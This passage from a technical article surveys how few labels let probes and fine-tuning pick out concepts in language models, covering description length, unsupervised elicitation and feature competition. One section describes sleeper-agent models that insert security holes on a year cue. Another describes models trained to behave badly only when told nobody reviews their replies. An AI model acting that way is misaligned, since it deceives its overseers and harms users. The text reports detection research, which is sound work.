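*S* is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, in units of A's mean squared radius *R*_A². The second term in the numerator reflects the fact that a few examples put the boundary in the wrong place when one cloud is wider than the other. With one photograph of each flower, the network recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. *O*_A and *O*_B measure how far the clouds extend along the line between their centres. *O*_A does not shrink with more examples, so a better linear classifier eventually outperforms one based on averages.

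*D*_A is the effective number of dimensions in which class A varies. If *R*ᵢ is the cloud's radius in direction *i*,

*D*_A = (Σ *R*ᵢ²)² / Σ *R*ᵢ⁴.

In the two-concept model, the radius is about *a* along *u* and σ in the other directions, so the sum of fourth powers is about *a*⁴ + *D*σ⁴. Dividing by *b*⁴ gives the interference term plus the noise term. This also explains the seemingly paradoxical result that classes with many dimensions are easier to learn from a few examples. Adding noisy directions of the same strength raises the number of labels needed, but spreading a fixed amount of variation over more directions lowers it.

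The formula omits a term that matters for labels on text. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* gives the full formula, in which this term measures whether the two classes vary in the same directions. The term is small when their directions of variation are unrelated. In the two-concept model, both classes vary along *u*, and the missing term accounts for half of the interference. True and false statements also vary in much the same ways, such as in topic and length, so the shorter formula would probably underestimate how many labels they need.

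Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicted errors well for ResNet50 and for recordings from 168 neurons in macaque monkeys. The theory allows accuracy to improve for different reasons. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) used brain scans to compare regions of the visual cortex. Differences in accuracy between regions came from the distance between class centres, whereas across most layers of artificial networks they came from the number of dimensions.

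### Alignment between a task and a representation

A concept can be spread over many directions, and a more general theory covers this case. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) studied learners that predict a new input's label from the labels of similar inputs, using a function called a kernel to measure similarity. For a linear probe, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs' activations. In very wide networks, a suitable kernel can also describe training all the weights.

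Any kernel splits into independent patterns called modes, each with an eigenvalue η that measures how much it contributes to similarity. In the two-concept model, *s* and *t* are modes with eigenvalues of about *a*² and *b*². After *P* labels, the regression has on average recovered a fraction

*P*η / (*P*η + κ)

of the target's component in a mode. The quantity κ depends on the penalty for large weights and on the modes that remain unlearned. Half of a component is in place at *P* = κ/η, so modes with large eigenvalues come first. A target with a component in a mode of eigenvalue zero never gets that part right, and the unlearned part acts as noise on the rest.

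While κ stays roughly constant, a concept one quarter as strong as its rival needs 16 times as many labels by this measure. For the mean-difference probe, the number of labels needed to overcome interference grew with the fourth power of the strength ratio, so the same concept needed 256 times as many. The methods differ because regression corrects for the salient direction as it fits the data, while averaging leaves every chance correlation at full strength. With a very heavy penalty, regression becomes the mean-difference probe and the fourth-power growth returns. The order in which a learner acquires concepts therefore depends mainly on the representation, but the number of labels a weak concept needs also depends heavily on the method.

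Canatar and colleagues define task-model alignment as the share of the target that lies in the strongest modes. They used the same kernel for two tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs of digits, but more of the 0-or-1 target lay in the top modes, and its error fell faster. The predicted error curves closely matched the experiments. Something similar happens while a network is still forming its representation. The image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) learned colour sooner when the training images had more contrast between the red and blue objects.

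Measuring alignment requires correct labels for many inputs, so it is more useful for explaining a learning curve than for predicting one when somebody has only twenty labels. The theory also assumes that the training and test inputs come from the same source. Checkervarty's probes were trained on AI-written conversations and tested on datasets from other sources, which may be one reason measurements of the test activations predicted so poorly how much data the probes needed.

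### From weights to bits

Penalising squared weights is equivalent to giving the weights *w* a prior density proportional to exp(−‖*w*‖²/2τ²), where τ sets their typical size. To separate the two values of a concept by a fixed margin, the probe needs a weight of 1/*a* along *u* for the salient concept or 1/*b* along *v* for the intended one. The logarithm of the prior density therefore falls by 1/(2τ²*a*²) for the salient concept and 1/(2τ²*b*²) for the intended one, which is 16 times as much when *a*/*b* = 4. The geometry of the representation thus determines how improbable each concept is under the prior, and this improbability appears in the Occam bound.

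Priors in turn determine codelengths, the measure that Voita and Titov applied to probes. A learner can predict each label by taking a vote of all the rules, weighted by their priors, and dropping rules as labels contradict them. If the correct rule has prior *P*, this learner gives the whole sequence of correct labels a probability of at least *P*, so encoding the labels takes at most log₂(1/*P*) bits, however many there are. For a concept with a prior of 2⁻⁵, that is at most five bits. Most of the 65 labels in the Occam example would need almost no bits to send, because such a learner could already predict them.

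Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) made an early attempt to measure a task's description length in a pretrained model by counting trainable numbers. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they fine-tuned models by adjusting only *d* numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into changes to all the weights. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

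For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was 207. The smaller and less thoroughly trained BERT-Base needed 1,608. The researchers also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling during pretraining, although the model had never seen those tasks. Larger models tended to have lower values as well, though the models in that comparison also differed in their training methods. (Later experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of the gain from fine-tuning with only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters.)

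Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as a description length, since 200 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. This gives only a loose estimate of how many labels a task needs. Two hundred 32-bit numbers take up 6,400 bits, for which the Occam bound with the earlier settings would require some 44,000 labels, but MRPC has about 3,700 training examples. Storing each number less precisely would narrow the gap, but the parameter count would still be a poor measure of how much information the labels had to supply.

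### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure that information directly. They start from the online codelength described earlier, also called the prequential codelength, and update the model after every example or batch in a single pass through *n* examples. Training can then continue for as many passes as it likes at no extra cost, since the receiver already has the labels. The excess description length, or EDL, is

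EDL = Σᵢ (−log₂ *p*ᵢ) − *n* × *L*_test,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives the correct label of example *i* before training on it, and *L*_test is the finished model's average cost per label on new examples.

Suppose eight training labels take 1, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 bits to encode, and the finished model needs 0.1 bits per label on a test set. The codelength is the total, 3.3 bits. Eight new labels would take 0.8 bits, so the EDL is the difference, 2.5 bits. EDL measures how much of the information in the training labels went into better predictions. On average, it cannot be negative as long as training does not make the model worse on new data. EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons between tasks must use the same method.

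Donoway and colleagues use several toy cases to show how EDL behaves. In one, the labels are random. Each yes-or-no label takes one bit to encode both during and after training, so the EDL is zero however much the model memorises.

A single example can also remove a lot of uncertainty. If eight rules give eight different answers to a question, seeing the correct answer identifies the rule and provides three bits. On average, however, a label can't provide more information about the rule than the label's own entropy. Donoway and colleagues write that a label with little entropy can carry as much information about the rule as there is uncertainty about it, which is wrong as an average. Suppose only one of the eight rules answers "yes". A "yes" would remove three bits of uncertainty, but it comes up one time in eight, and a "no" removes only about 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54. One worked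 answer of several sentences can convey a great deal about a task, but a true-or-false judgement averages one bit at best, so a few such judgements can identify a concept only if the model has already narrowed the possibilities.

A rule that matters only for rare inputs has little effect on EDL. If it reduces the loss by Δ bits on a share π of inputs, it reduces the average loss by πΔ bits. Examples that distinguish the intended concept from a rival are often rare. If the two disagree on 1% of inputs, and getting each of those right reduces the loss by one bit, the test loss falls by 0.01 bits per label.

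A model may also need to learn a format, such as writing "The answer is" before each answer. This can be misleading because the format is easy to learn, so the first examples bring a quick improvement unrelated to the ability of interest. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words of the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

### Elicitation and teaching

EDL is meant to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has but does not show from fine-tuning that teaches an ability it lacks. A test before fine-tuning may give the same poor score in both cases.

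If the model only has to identify which of its abilities the task calls for, a fixed number of bits settles the matter. The EDL soon levels off, and the EDL per example falls as the training set grows. Teaching looks different when an ability has many separate parts. Suppose a task has *K* equally common parts, and one example of a part is enough to learn it and save Δ bits on each later case. The expected EDL per example is then

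(*K*Δ/*n*) [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*)*e*^(−*n*/*K*)].

With few examples, EDL per example is about *n*Δ/2*K*, so it rises with *n*. At this stage, most test cases still involve parts the model has not seen, and new examples don't make earlier ones less useful. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79*K* examples and then falls. A rise is therefore a sign of teaching, and a fall from the start is a sign of elicitation, once the effect of learning the format is excluded.

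*Bits That Count* found both patterns across several model families and kinds of task. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to produce much of that performance. A task could need little information just because it is simple, since even a model with no relevant knowledge can learn one new fact from very little. The best evidence therefore comes from changing what the model knows while keeping the task the same. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand, in a different notation, made a later multiplication task look like elicitation and cut the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

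Many cases lie between eliciting knowledge a model already has and teaching it something new. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on pairings of medical terms and their code numbers. Some pairings were already present in the model, but too weakly for it to produce them reliably. This partial knowledge was the strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a pairing, so the same training run was closer to elicitation for some facts and to teaching for others.

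EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve and how much information that takes, but not which concept produced the improvement. In the film-review example, a model that learns to predict from length after three or four labels has a small EDL that levels off immediately, and it does well on new reviews from the same source. Every sign described here would indicate successful elicitation, even though length is not the intended concept.

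## Concepts that a handful of labels can pick out

In many experiments, researchers have picked out a concept with few labels, sometimes a few hundred, sometimes two and sometimes none. But most of these experiments use concepts that are very common in pretraining text, such as truth, helpfulness and mathematical correctness. Their success is weaker evidence that a few labels can pick out concepts the text rarely mentions.

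### A few hundred labels

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used sentences from company reports and news articles, 2,000 for each of three topics. Three experts had labelled the sentences by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance matters. The researchers fitted a linear probe at nearly every layer of four frozen language models and combined the layers' scores. They also asked the same models a yes-or-no question about each sentence. With 100 labels, the probe was as accurate as the model's own answer in eight of the twelve combinations of model and topic. With 250 labels, it was as accurate in eleven.

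With all the labels, the best probes reached 95% on environmental sentences, 92% on social ones and 86% on governance. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that governance came last because text about it is rarer. This explanation fits their results with a much simpler classifier, which used no pretrained model, only the words and word pairs in each sentence. It reached 88% on environmental sentences and 86% on governance, so the activations added 6.8 points for the environment and only 0.8 for governance. A classifier that other researchers had fine-tuned for governance got 90%, which shows there was more to learn about the topic.

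The figure of 100 labels slightly understates how much labelled data was used. Each sentence went into the model inside a fixed instruction, and the researchers had compared several wordings of that instruction partly by the probe's accuracy on all 2,000 labelled sentences. Someone with only 100 labels would have to choose the wording using those.

Galatolo and Beloucif trained their probe for chatbot preferences, described earlier, on 500 labelled pairs of replies. They then used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained a chatbot on the result using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's weights so that the preferred reply in each pair becomes more likely relative to the other. They used another language model to judge which chatbot's answers were better.

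They compared this chatbot with one trained directly on the same 500 pairs, using five base models. The chatbot with the probe's labels won more often for four of them, and for the largest model it won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. When the direct method was given 1,000 labels, the probe with 500 still did better for four of the five models, but when the direct method had 2,500, the probe did worse for all five. So for most of the models, 500 labels spread by the probe were as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels used directly. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where the probe had a very small lead at 500 and had lost it by 1,000.

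When Galatolo and Beloucif varied the probe's training set from 10 pairs to 1,000, the resulting chatbot began to improve only after about 100 pairs, and the gains became small after 500. Noise in the labels is probably part of the reason so many pairs were needed.

Llama 2 cannot have memorised the preference labels in the Nectar dataset, because it came out in July 2023 and Nectar came out that November. A probe on Llama 2 still got 78% of Nectar pairs right. However, "a better answer" is still a familiar concept, because people praise and criticise one another's answers all over the internet. The method also seems less dependent on mainstream taste than one might fear. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, a pretrained model's activations separated preferred from rejected replies about as well as in the standard datasets. In versions already trained as assistants,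 much or all of that separation was gone.

### Ten labels from each of 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a single direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect answers whatever the task. They trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on eight others from different kinds of task, such as summarising news and answering trivia questions. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the probes averaged about 70% accuracy, compared with 65% from asking the model whether each answer was correct. Training on 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

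Ten examples from each of 41 datasets make 410 labels, and their variety mattered more than their number. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored 82% on new questions from that set but 54% on the eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Many accidental features can fit the labels within one dataset, but examples from forty others rule out most of them without anyone having to identify them first.

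This experiment also has hidden labels, and many more of them. The probe read only a few of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and the researchers chose those heads using another 100 labelled examples from each dataset, or about 4,100 in all. The probe may also have learned something other than truth. Where a dataset came with only correct answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write the false ones, so signs of machine writing could help the probe identify them. Pretraining text also covers truth about as well as it can cover any concept, at least for trivia and news.

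### One pair of sentences

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built the probe with the smallest training set. It was for "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024. The probe used the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the model was about to misbehave.

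The researchers trained a probe on two short texts. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" at a middle layer, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay in that direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentions code, security or a year.

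Two labels can pick out a concept only if it dominates the activations, and in the sleeper-agent model it did. Across coding prompts, the direction of greatest variation in the middle layers closely tracked whether the model would misbehave. When prompts differ that much along one direction, a probe can separate them even if it points well away from that direction. Random directions separated the prompts poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from factual questions, each paired with one true and one false answer, reached up to 0.987. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

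The concept "about to insert a security hole because it is 2024" is uncommon in pretraining text. It became salient because Anthropic trained the model on it. The researchers suspect this too, and they leave open whether the feature would stand out in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Fine-tuning on a budget

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how best to spend a fixed labeling budget when a correct label costs one unit and a label from a small, often mistaken model costs a tenth of that. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the poor labels first and then on the correct ones. The budget included the labels used to decide when to stop training.

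The best way to divide the budget between poor and correct labels depended on its size. Up to 64 units, buying only poor labels worked best. Between 256 and 512 units, the best choice was a large batch of poor labels followed by some correct ones, and from about 1,000 units it was best to buy only correct labels. Poor labels are right often enough to improve the model at first, but adding more eventually stops helping, and after that one correct label helps more than ten poor ones.

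Mallen and Belrose also tried putting two labelled examples into every prompt during fine-tuning. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks on everyday reasoning and reading.

| Budget (units) | Fine-tuning (%) | Fine-tuning with two examples in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 | 63 |
| 65 | 70 | 75 |
| 257 | 77 | 77 |
| 1,025 | 82 | 84 |
| 4,097 | 87 | 88 |

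The largest gain was five points, at a budget where the best plan included no correct labels. Repeated runs varied by two or three points, so the smaller differences may be noise. The two examples helped about as much with incorrect labels as with correct ones, which suggests that they helped by indicating the kind of task. Mallen and Belrose attribute the gain to greater salience, though they did not measure salience.

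Another experiment repeated the fine-tuning on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with three models. Training on between 256 and 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but it brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

That last comparison is confounded. The Llama models got a new output layer with random weights, which had to be learned from the labels, while GPT-4o-mini kept its existing one and answered "Yes" or "No". OpenAI had also trained it as an assistant, which may have made its ability to answer exam questions especially easy to elicit. Mallen and Belrose call the results weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples. They also note that pretraining text covers most of the abilities in current benchmarks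 well, and they expect few-shot prompting in particular to do worse on tasks further from that text.

### Training very few weights

Another way to test whether an ability is already present is to train so few parameters that fine-tuning could hardly add it. As mentioned earlier, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. In a model with 8 billion weights, 10,000 parameters are about one in every 800,000. The pattern held across model families, sizes and kinds of task, and also in models trained to reason at length before answering.

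Nobody picked those parameters for their connection to the task, so most of the ability must have been there beforehand, unless the task was very simple. As with intrinsic dimension, though, a task that needs few parameters may still need many labels.

The multiplication experiment described earlier ruled out simplicity as the explanation by keeping the task the same and changing what the model had already learned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on five pairs of models, all built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained one model in each pair to have a bad habit, such as going along with flaws in the user's reasoning, that appeared only when the prompt said nobody would review the replies. They could not tell the two models apart using ten standard prompting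 attacks. They then fine-tuned both on 450 blatant examples of the habit, without the cue, updating a random 5% of the trainable weights. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit then showed it more strongly than the other model. This difference disappeared when too many weights were updated, since a model can then learn the habit from scratch.

A similar test covered habits that nobody had deliberately added to the model. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. Training 5% of the weights in a small add-on to the model brought this out about as fully as training all of them. Getting the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, required training at least 25% of those weights.

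The Greek result suggests that a concept can be common in pretraining text and still be hard to specify with a few labels. Greek is not rare in that text, and Gemma can write it, but Gemma had no tendency to reply in Greek to a question in English. Fine-tuning had to supply that tendency, whereas the tendency towards distress was already there.

### No labels at all

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did away with the labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a set of examples so that each label is easy to predict from the others. If one familiar concept explains all the labels, the model can infer any of them from the rest. The method scores a set of labels with

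*U* = α Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*,

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to label *y*ᵢ on example *x*ᵢ, *I* counts the contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between the two. Wen and colleagues usually started with α = 50.

Consider four claims: 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 14. Suppose that when all four are labeled correctly, the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three labeled claims. The logarithms add up to −0.42, so *U* is about −21. Reversing all four labels would also avoid contradictions, but the model would give the reversed labels much lower probabilities. If each had a probability of 0.3, *U* would be about −241.

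Calling all four claims true is a more serious threat, because a label is very easy to predict when every other label is the same. With a probability of 0.95 for each, the first term is about −10. Two different answers to one sum cannot both be right, so there are two contradictions, and the formula counts each pair in both orders. Even so, *U* is about −14, which beats the correct labels. Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score left many contradictions in place, so their search also repairs them directly:

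1. Pick a few examples, typically eight, label them at random and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. It can also be one that already has a label, which gives the method a chance to correct mistakes.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and take the label that the model finds most likely.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way to label the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
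5. Keep the change if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen by an amount *d*, keep the change with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. Early in the search this lets the method escape from a bad start.
6. Return to step 2. Each example takes two to four rounds on average.

The finished labels then serve as ordinary training data. Wen and colleagues compared them with other labels for the same examples, using Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics and the 70B version for the rest.

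| Accuracy (%) by source of labels | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution correct?) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true?) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Blog posts (which author is male?) | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Part of the reason ICM could beat the human labels on Alpaca is that those labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test used the majority view of four. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

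ICM's mistakes do less damage than random ones. When Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped enough at random to match ICM's accuracy, prompts with the resulting labels did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's labels. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

In a further test of the method, on a commercial model, a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies for which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". A reward model (one that scores replies) learned from these labels and was then used to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained in the same way from high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so the result depends on how accurately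 that model scores replies.

Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat those trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reward models trained on 5,000 human labels were slightly worse than the ICM ones for Haiku but better for Sonnet. This fits an earlier result from *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in which a Haiku assistant trained without human labels outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

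### Why simpler methods do nearly as well

Later work has made ICM look less special. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few randomly labelled examples into the prompt. On Wen and colleagues' datasets, this alone recovered 53 to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example performed within a point of correct labels.

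They then removed contradictions from the model's own predictions, put the remaining predictions into the next prompt as examples, and repeated the process. This recovered 83 to 100% of the gap with prompts, and 91 to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning. This simpler method was also much faster. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256.

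Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the run finished. They also found a leak in TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues had used the correct labels to decide which answers contradicted one another, and this revealed which answers to a question had to share a label. If one answer was easy for the model to classify as false, the consistency rule then labeled the rest of its group correctly. Wen and colleagues found that the method did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without this rule, so the leak doesn't explain the whole result. The GSM8K result is still safer to rely on, because its consistency rule needs only the solutions' final answers.

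With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this difference to correct labels teaching the model something new in the larger training runs, which its own predictions cannot do.

If random labels work almost as well as correct ones, the labels can't be what tells the model which concept to use. The prompt does that. It asks whether a claim is true or whether one reply is more helpful than another, and the model already knows what those words mean. This is a much easier situation than the one in Si and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-3 saw reviews labelled 0 or 1 with no hint of the task. So "no labels" does not mean that nobody specified the concept. Somebody named it, and that works only when the name means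 the same thing to the model as to the person using it. (When Wen and colleagues asked for the "better" poem but privately meant the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.)

Wen and colleagues address the worry that the models had seen the benchmarks in pretraining. They point out that Llama did little better than chance on most of them without examples, and that Claude's pretraining text did not include the data for the Claude assistant. This is good evidence against memorised answers, but the concepts were still familiar to the models. The method was only meant for familiar concepts, since Wen and colleagues start from the premise that pretrained models already represent truth, correctness and helpfulness well.

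The benchmarks are convenient in other ways too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmarks often contain no feature more salient to the model than truth, have about as many true examples as false ones, and include only questions the model can answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages, and no method they tried did reliably well on any of them.

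## When the labels fit two concepts

A few labels work well when the intended concept has no strong competitor. Otherwise, which concept the model learns depends largely on how easily it can extract each one and on how many of the labelled examples distinguish them.

### Ease of extraction and evidence

Models that judge whether one sentence implies another often rely on shared words. BERT, a language model from 2018, treated "The lawyer followed the judge" as implying "The judge followed the lawyer", even though a probe could read who did what to whom from its activations with more than 90% accuracy. In the training data, 10% of the examples with this kind of overlap were not cases of implication, so there was some evidence against the shortcut.

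Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities together predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. The first is relative extractability, the rival feature's codelength divided by the intended feature's, which exceeds 1 when the intended feature is easier to extract. The second is the evidence against the rival, measured as the share of training examples that have the rival feature but not the intended one.

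The first experiments trained small networks from scratch on strings of ten numbers, where the rival feature was always whether the string contained a 2. In one task the intended feature was whether the string contained a 1, which was about as easy to extract as the rival (0.29 kilobits, against 0.36). The network stopped making errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training strings contradicted the rival. In another task the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which was much harder to extract (398 kilobits). That network kept making errors even when a large share of its training strings contradicted the rival.

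Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with 2,000 training sentences and 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the rival was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. With "wounds" instead of "wound", it has only the rival.

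For each pair, the researchers looked for the smallest share of disambiguating examples that made the model almost perfect. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to its rival, the smaller that share was, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. When the intended feature was the easier one, the models learned it without any disambiguating examples. In most cases the ratio of the codelengths predicted the outcome better than either codelength alone, further evidence that salience depends on the alternatives. Both models were able to learn every intended feature, exceeding 99% accuracy on each when the researchers tested it in isolation.

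Part of the correlation is unsurprising. Lovering and colleagues measured the intended feature's codelength by training the whole model, with no weights frozen, to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the rival. The disambiguating examples in the main experiment teach that same distinction, so the correlation partly shows that a distinction which takes many examples to learn by itself also takes many to learn as part of a larger task. The researchers also point out that they did not change a feature's extractability and measure the effect, so they have not shown that it causes the model's choice.

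Their training sets also fitted a third rule, "intended and rival together". Every example had both features, neither feature, or only the rival, so the labels could not distinguish this rule from "intended", just as the labels on a set of film reviews can fit both "positive" and "positive and long". Only an example with the intended feature alone can separate the two rules. Such sentences were often hard to construct, and the language-model tests did not include any.

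### Learning from rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested such cases in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained the small GPT-2 model to continue film reviews, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded positive text when the prompt had the intended feature and negative text when it did not. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The intended feature was a rating above six, and the competing feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

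The results on prompts with only the rival feature followed the earlier pattern. For the most extractable intended feature, GPT-2 earned high rewards without any disambiguating examples. For three features that were harder to extract, these examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

The 50% figure is probably not a success, though. Prompts with only the rival feature call for negative text, so a model that always writes negative text does perfectly on them. When that task included many disambiguating examples, rewards fell sharply on the prompts that called for positive text. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to ignore the prompt and always write negative text.

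On prompts with only the intended feature, disambiguating examples helped in the rating task but did not reliably help in most of the other tasks. One possible reason is that GPT-2 learned to respond to the two features in combination. Disambiguating examples can therefore rule out one competing concept without ruling out another.

### Pointing to a concept in a prompt

Few-shot prompts have room for fewer disambiguating examples, but a user can also describe the concept in words. Si and colleagues, whose ambiguous film reviews were discussed earlier, compared disambiguating examples with such descriptions.

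The features GPT-3 used depended on its training. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the original model tended to use surface features such as shared words, while a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions tended to use the meaning. On online comments, neither version showed a clear bias between toxicity and other features, such as the group a comment mentioned.

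Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature in four ways. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", added a written instruction, added a stock explanation after each example, or replaced half of the sixteen examples with disambiguating ones. The table shows how often the instruction-trained model followed the intended feature when the competing feature was whether one sentence implies another, with 50% meaning no preference.

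| Answers following the intended feature (%) | Genre (government or fiction) | Length | Negation | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.7 | 27.3 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| Meaningful label words | 95.5 | 22.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| Instruction | 70.7 | 34.1 | 63.4 | 35.4 |
| Explanations | 76.4 | 53.8 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Disambiguating examples | 66.0 | 40.1 | 35.4 | 51.9 |

In the last row, eight of the sixteen examples contradicted implication, so it predicted the labels no better than chance, while the intended feature fitted all sixteen. The model still followed length only 40% of the time and negation 35%. A learner that simply chose the best-fitting rule would have switched to the intended feature. This suggests that the model was partly matching the prompt to a task it already knew. Naming the concept worked very well for genre, which is easy to name and recognise, but did not help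 with length.

Instructions had little effect on the original GPT-3. On average across all the tasks, they moved its answers 2 points away from the less standard feature, while they moved the instruction-trained version's answers 24 points towards it. Disambiguating examples moved the two models' answers towards that feature by 19 and 21 points, respectively.

BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are old models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current ones. But experiments from 2026 show that newer models still have the basic problem, especially when nobody supplies correct labels for the task itself.

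### Probes trained without labels

When there are no labels, every concept fits them, and an unsupervised method has to use some other property to find the intended one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that uses the logic of negation, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then fits a linear probe to the two sets of activations. If *p*⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ its probability for the "No" version, the probe minimises

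[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

added up over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. Before fitting the probe, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activations and the average "No" activations, so that the probe does not just learn which word came last.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions has this structure, contrary to the hope that few features other than truth would. For example, the property could be having an even number of letters. If *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with that property, and the reverse for all others, both terms are zero for every question, which is the best possible score. The proof shows that nothing in the formula favours truth, so the result must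 depend on which features stand out in the activations. It does not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it.

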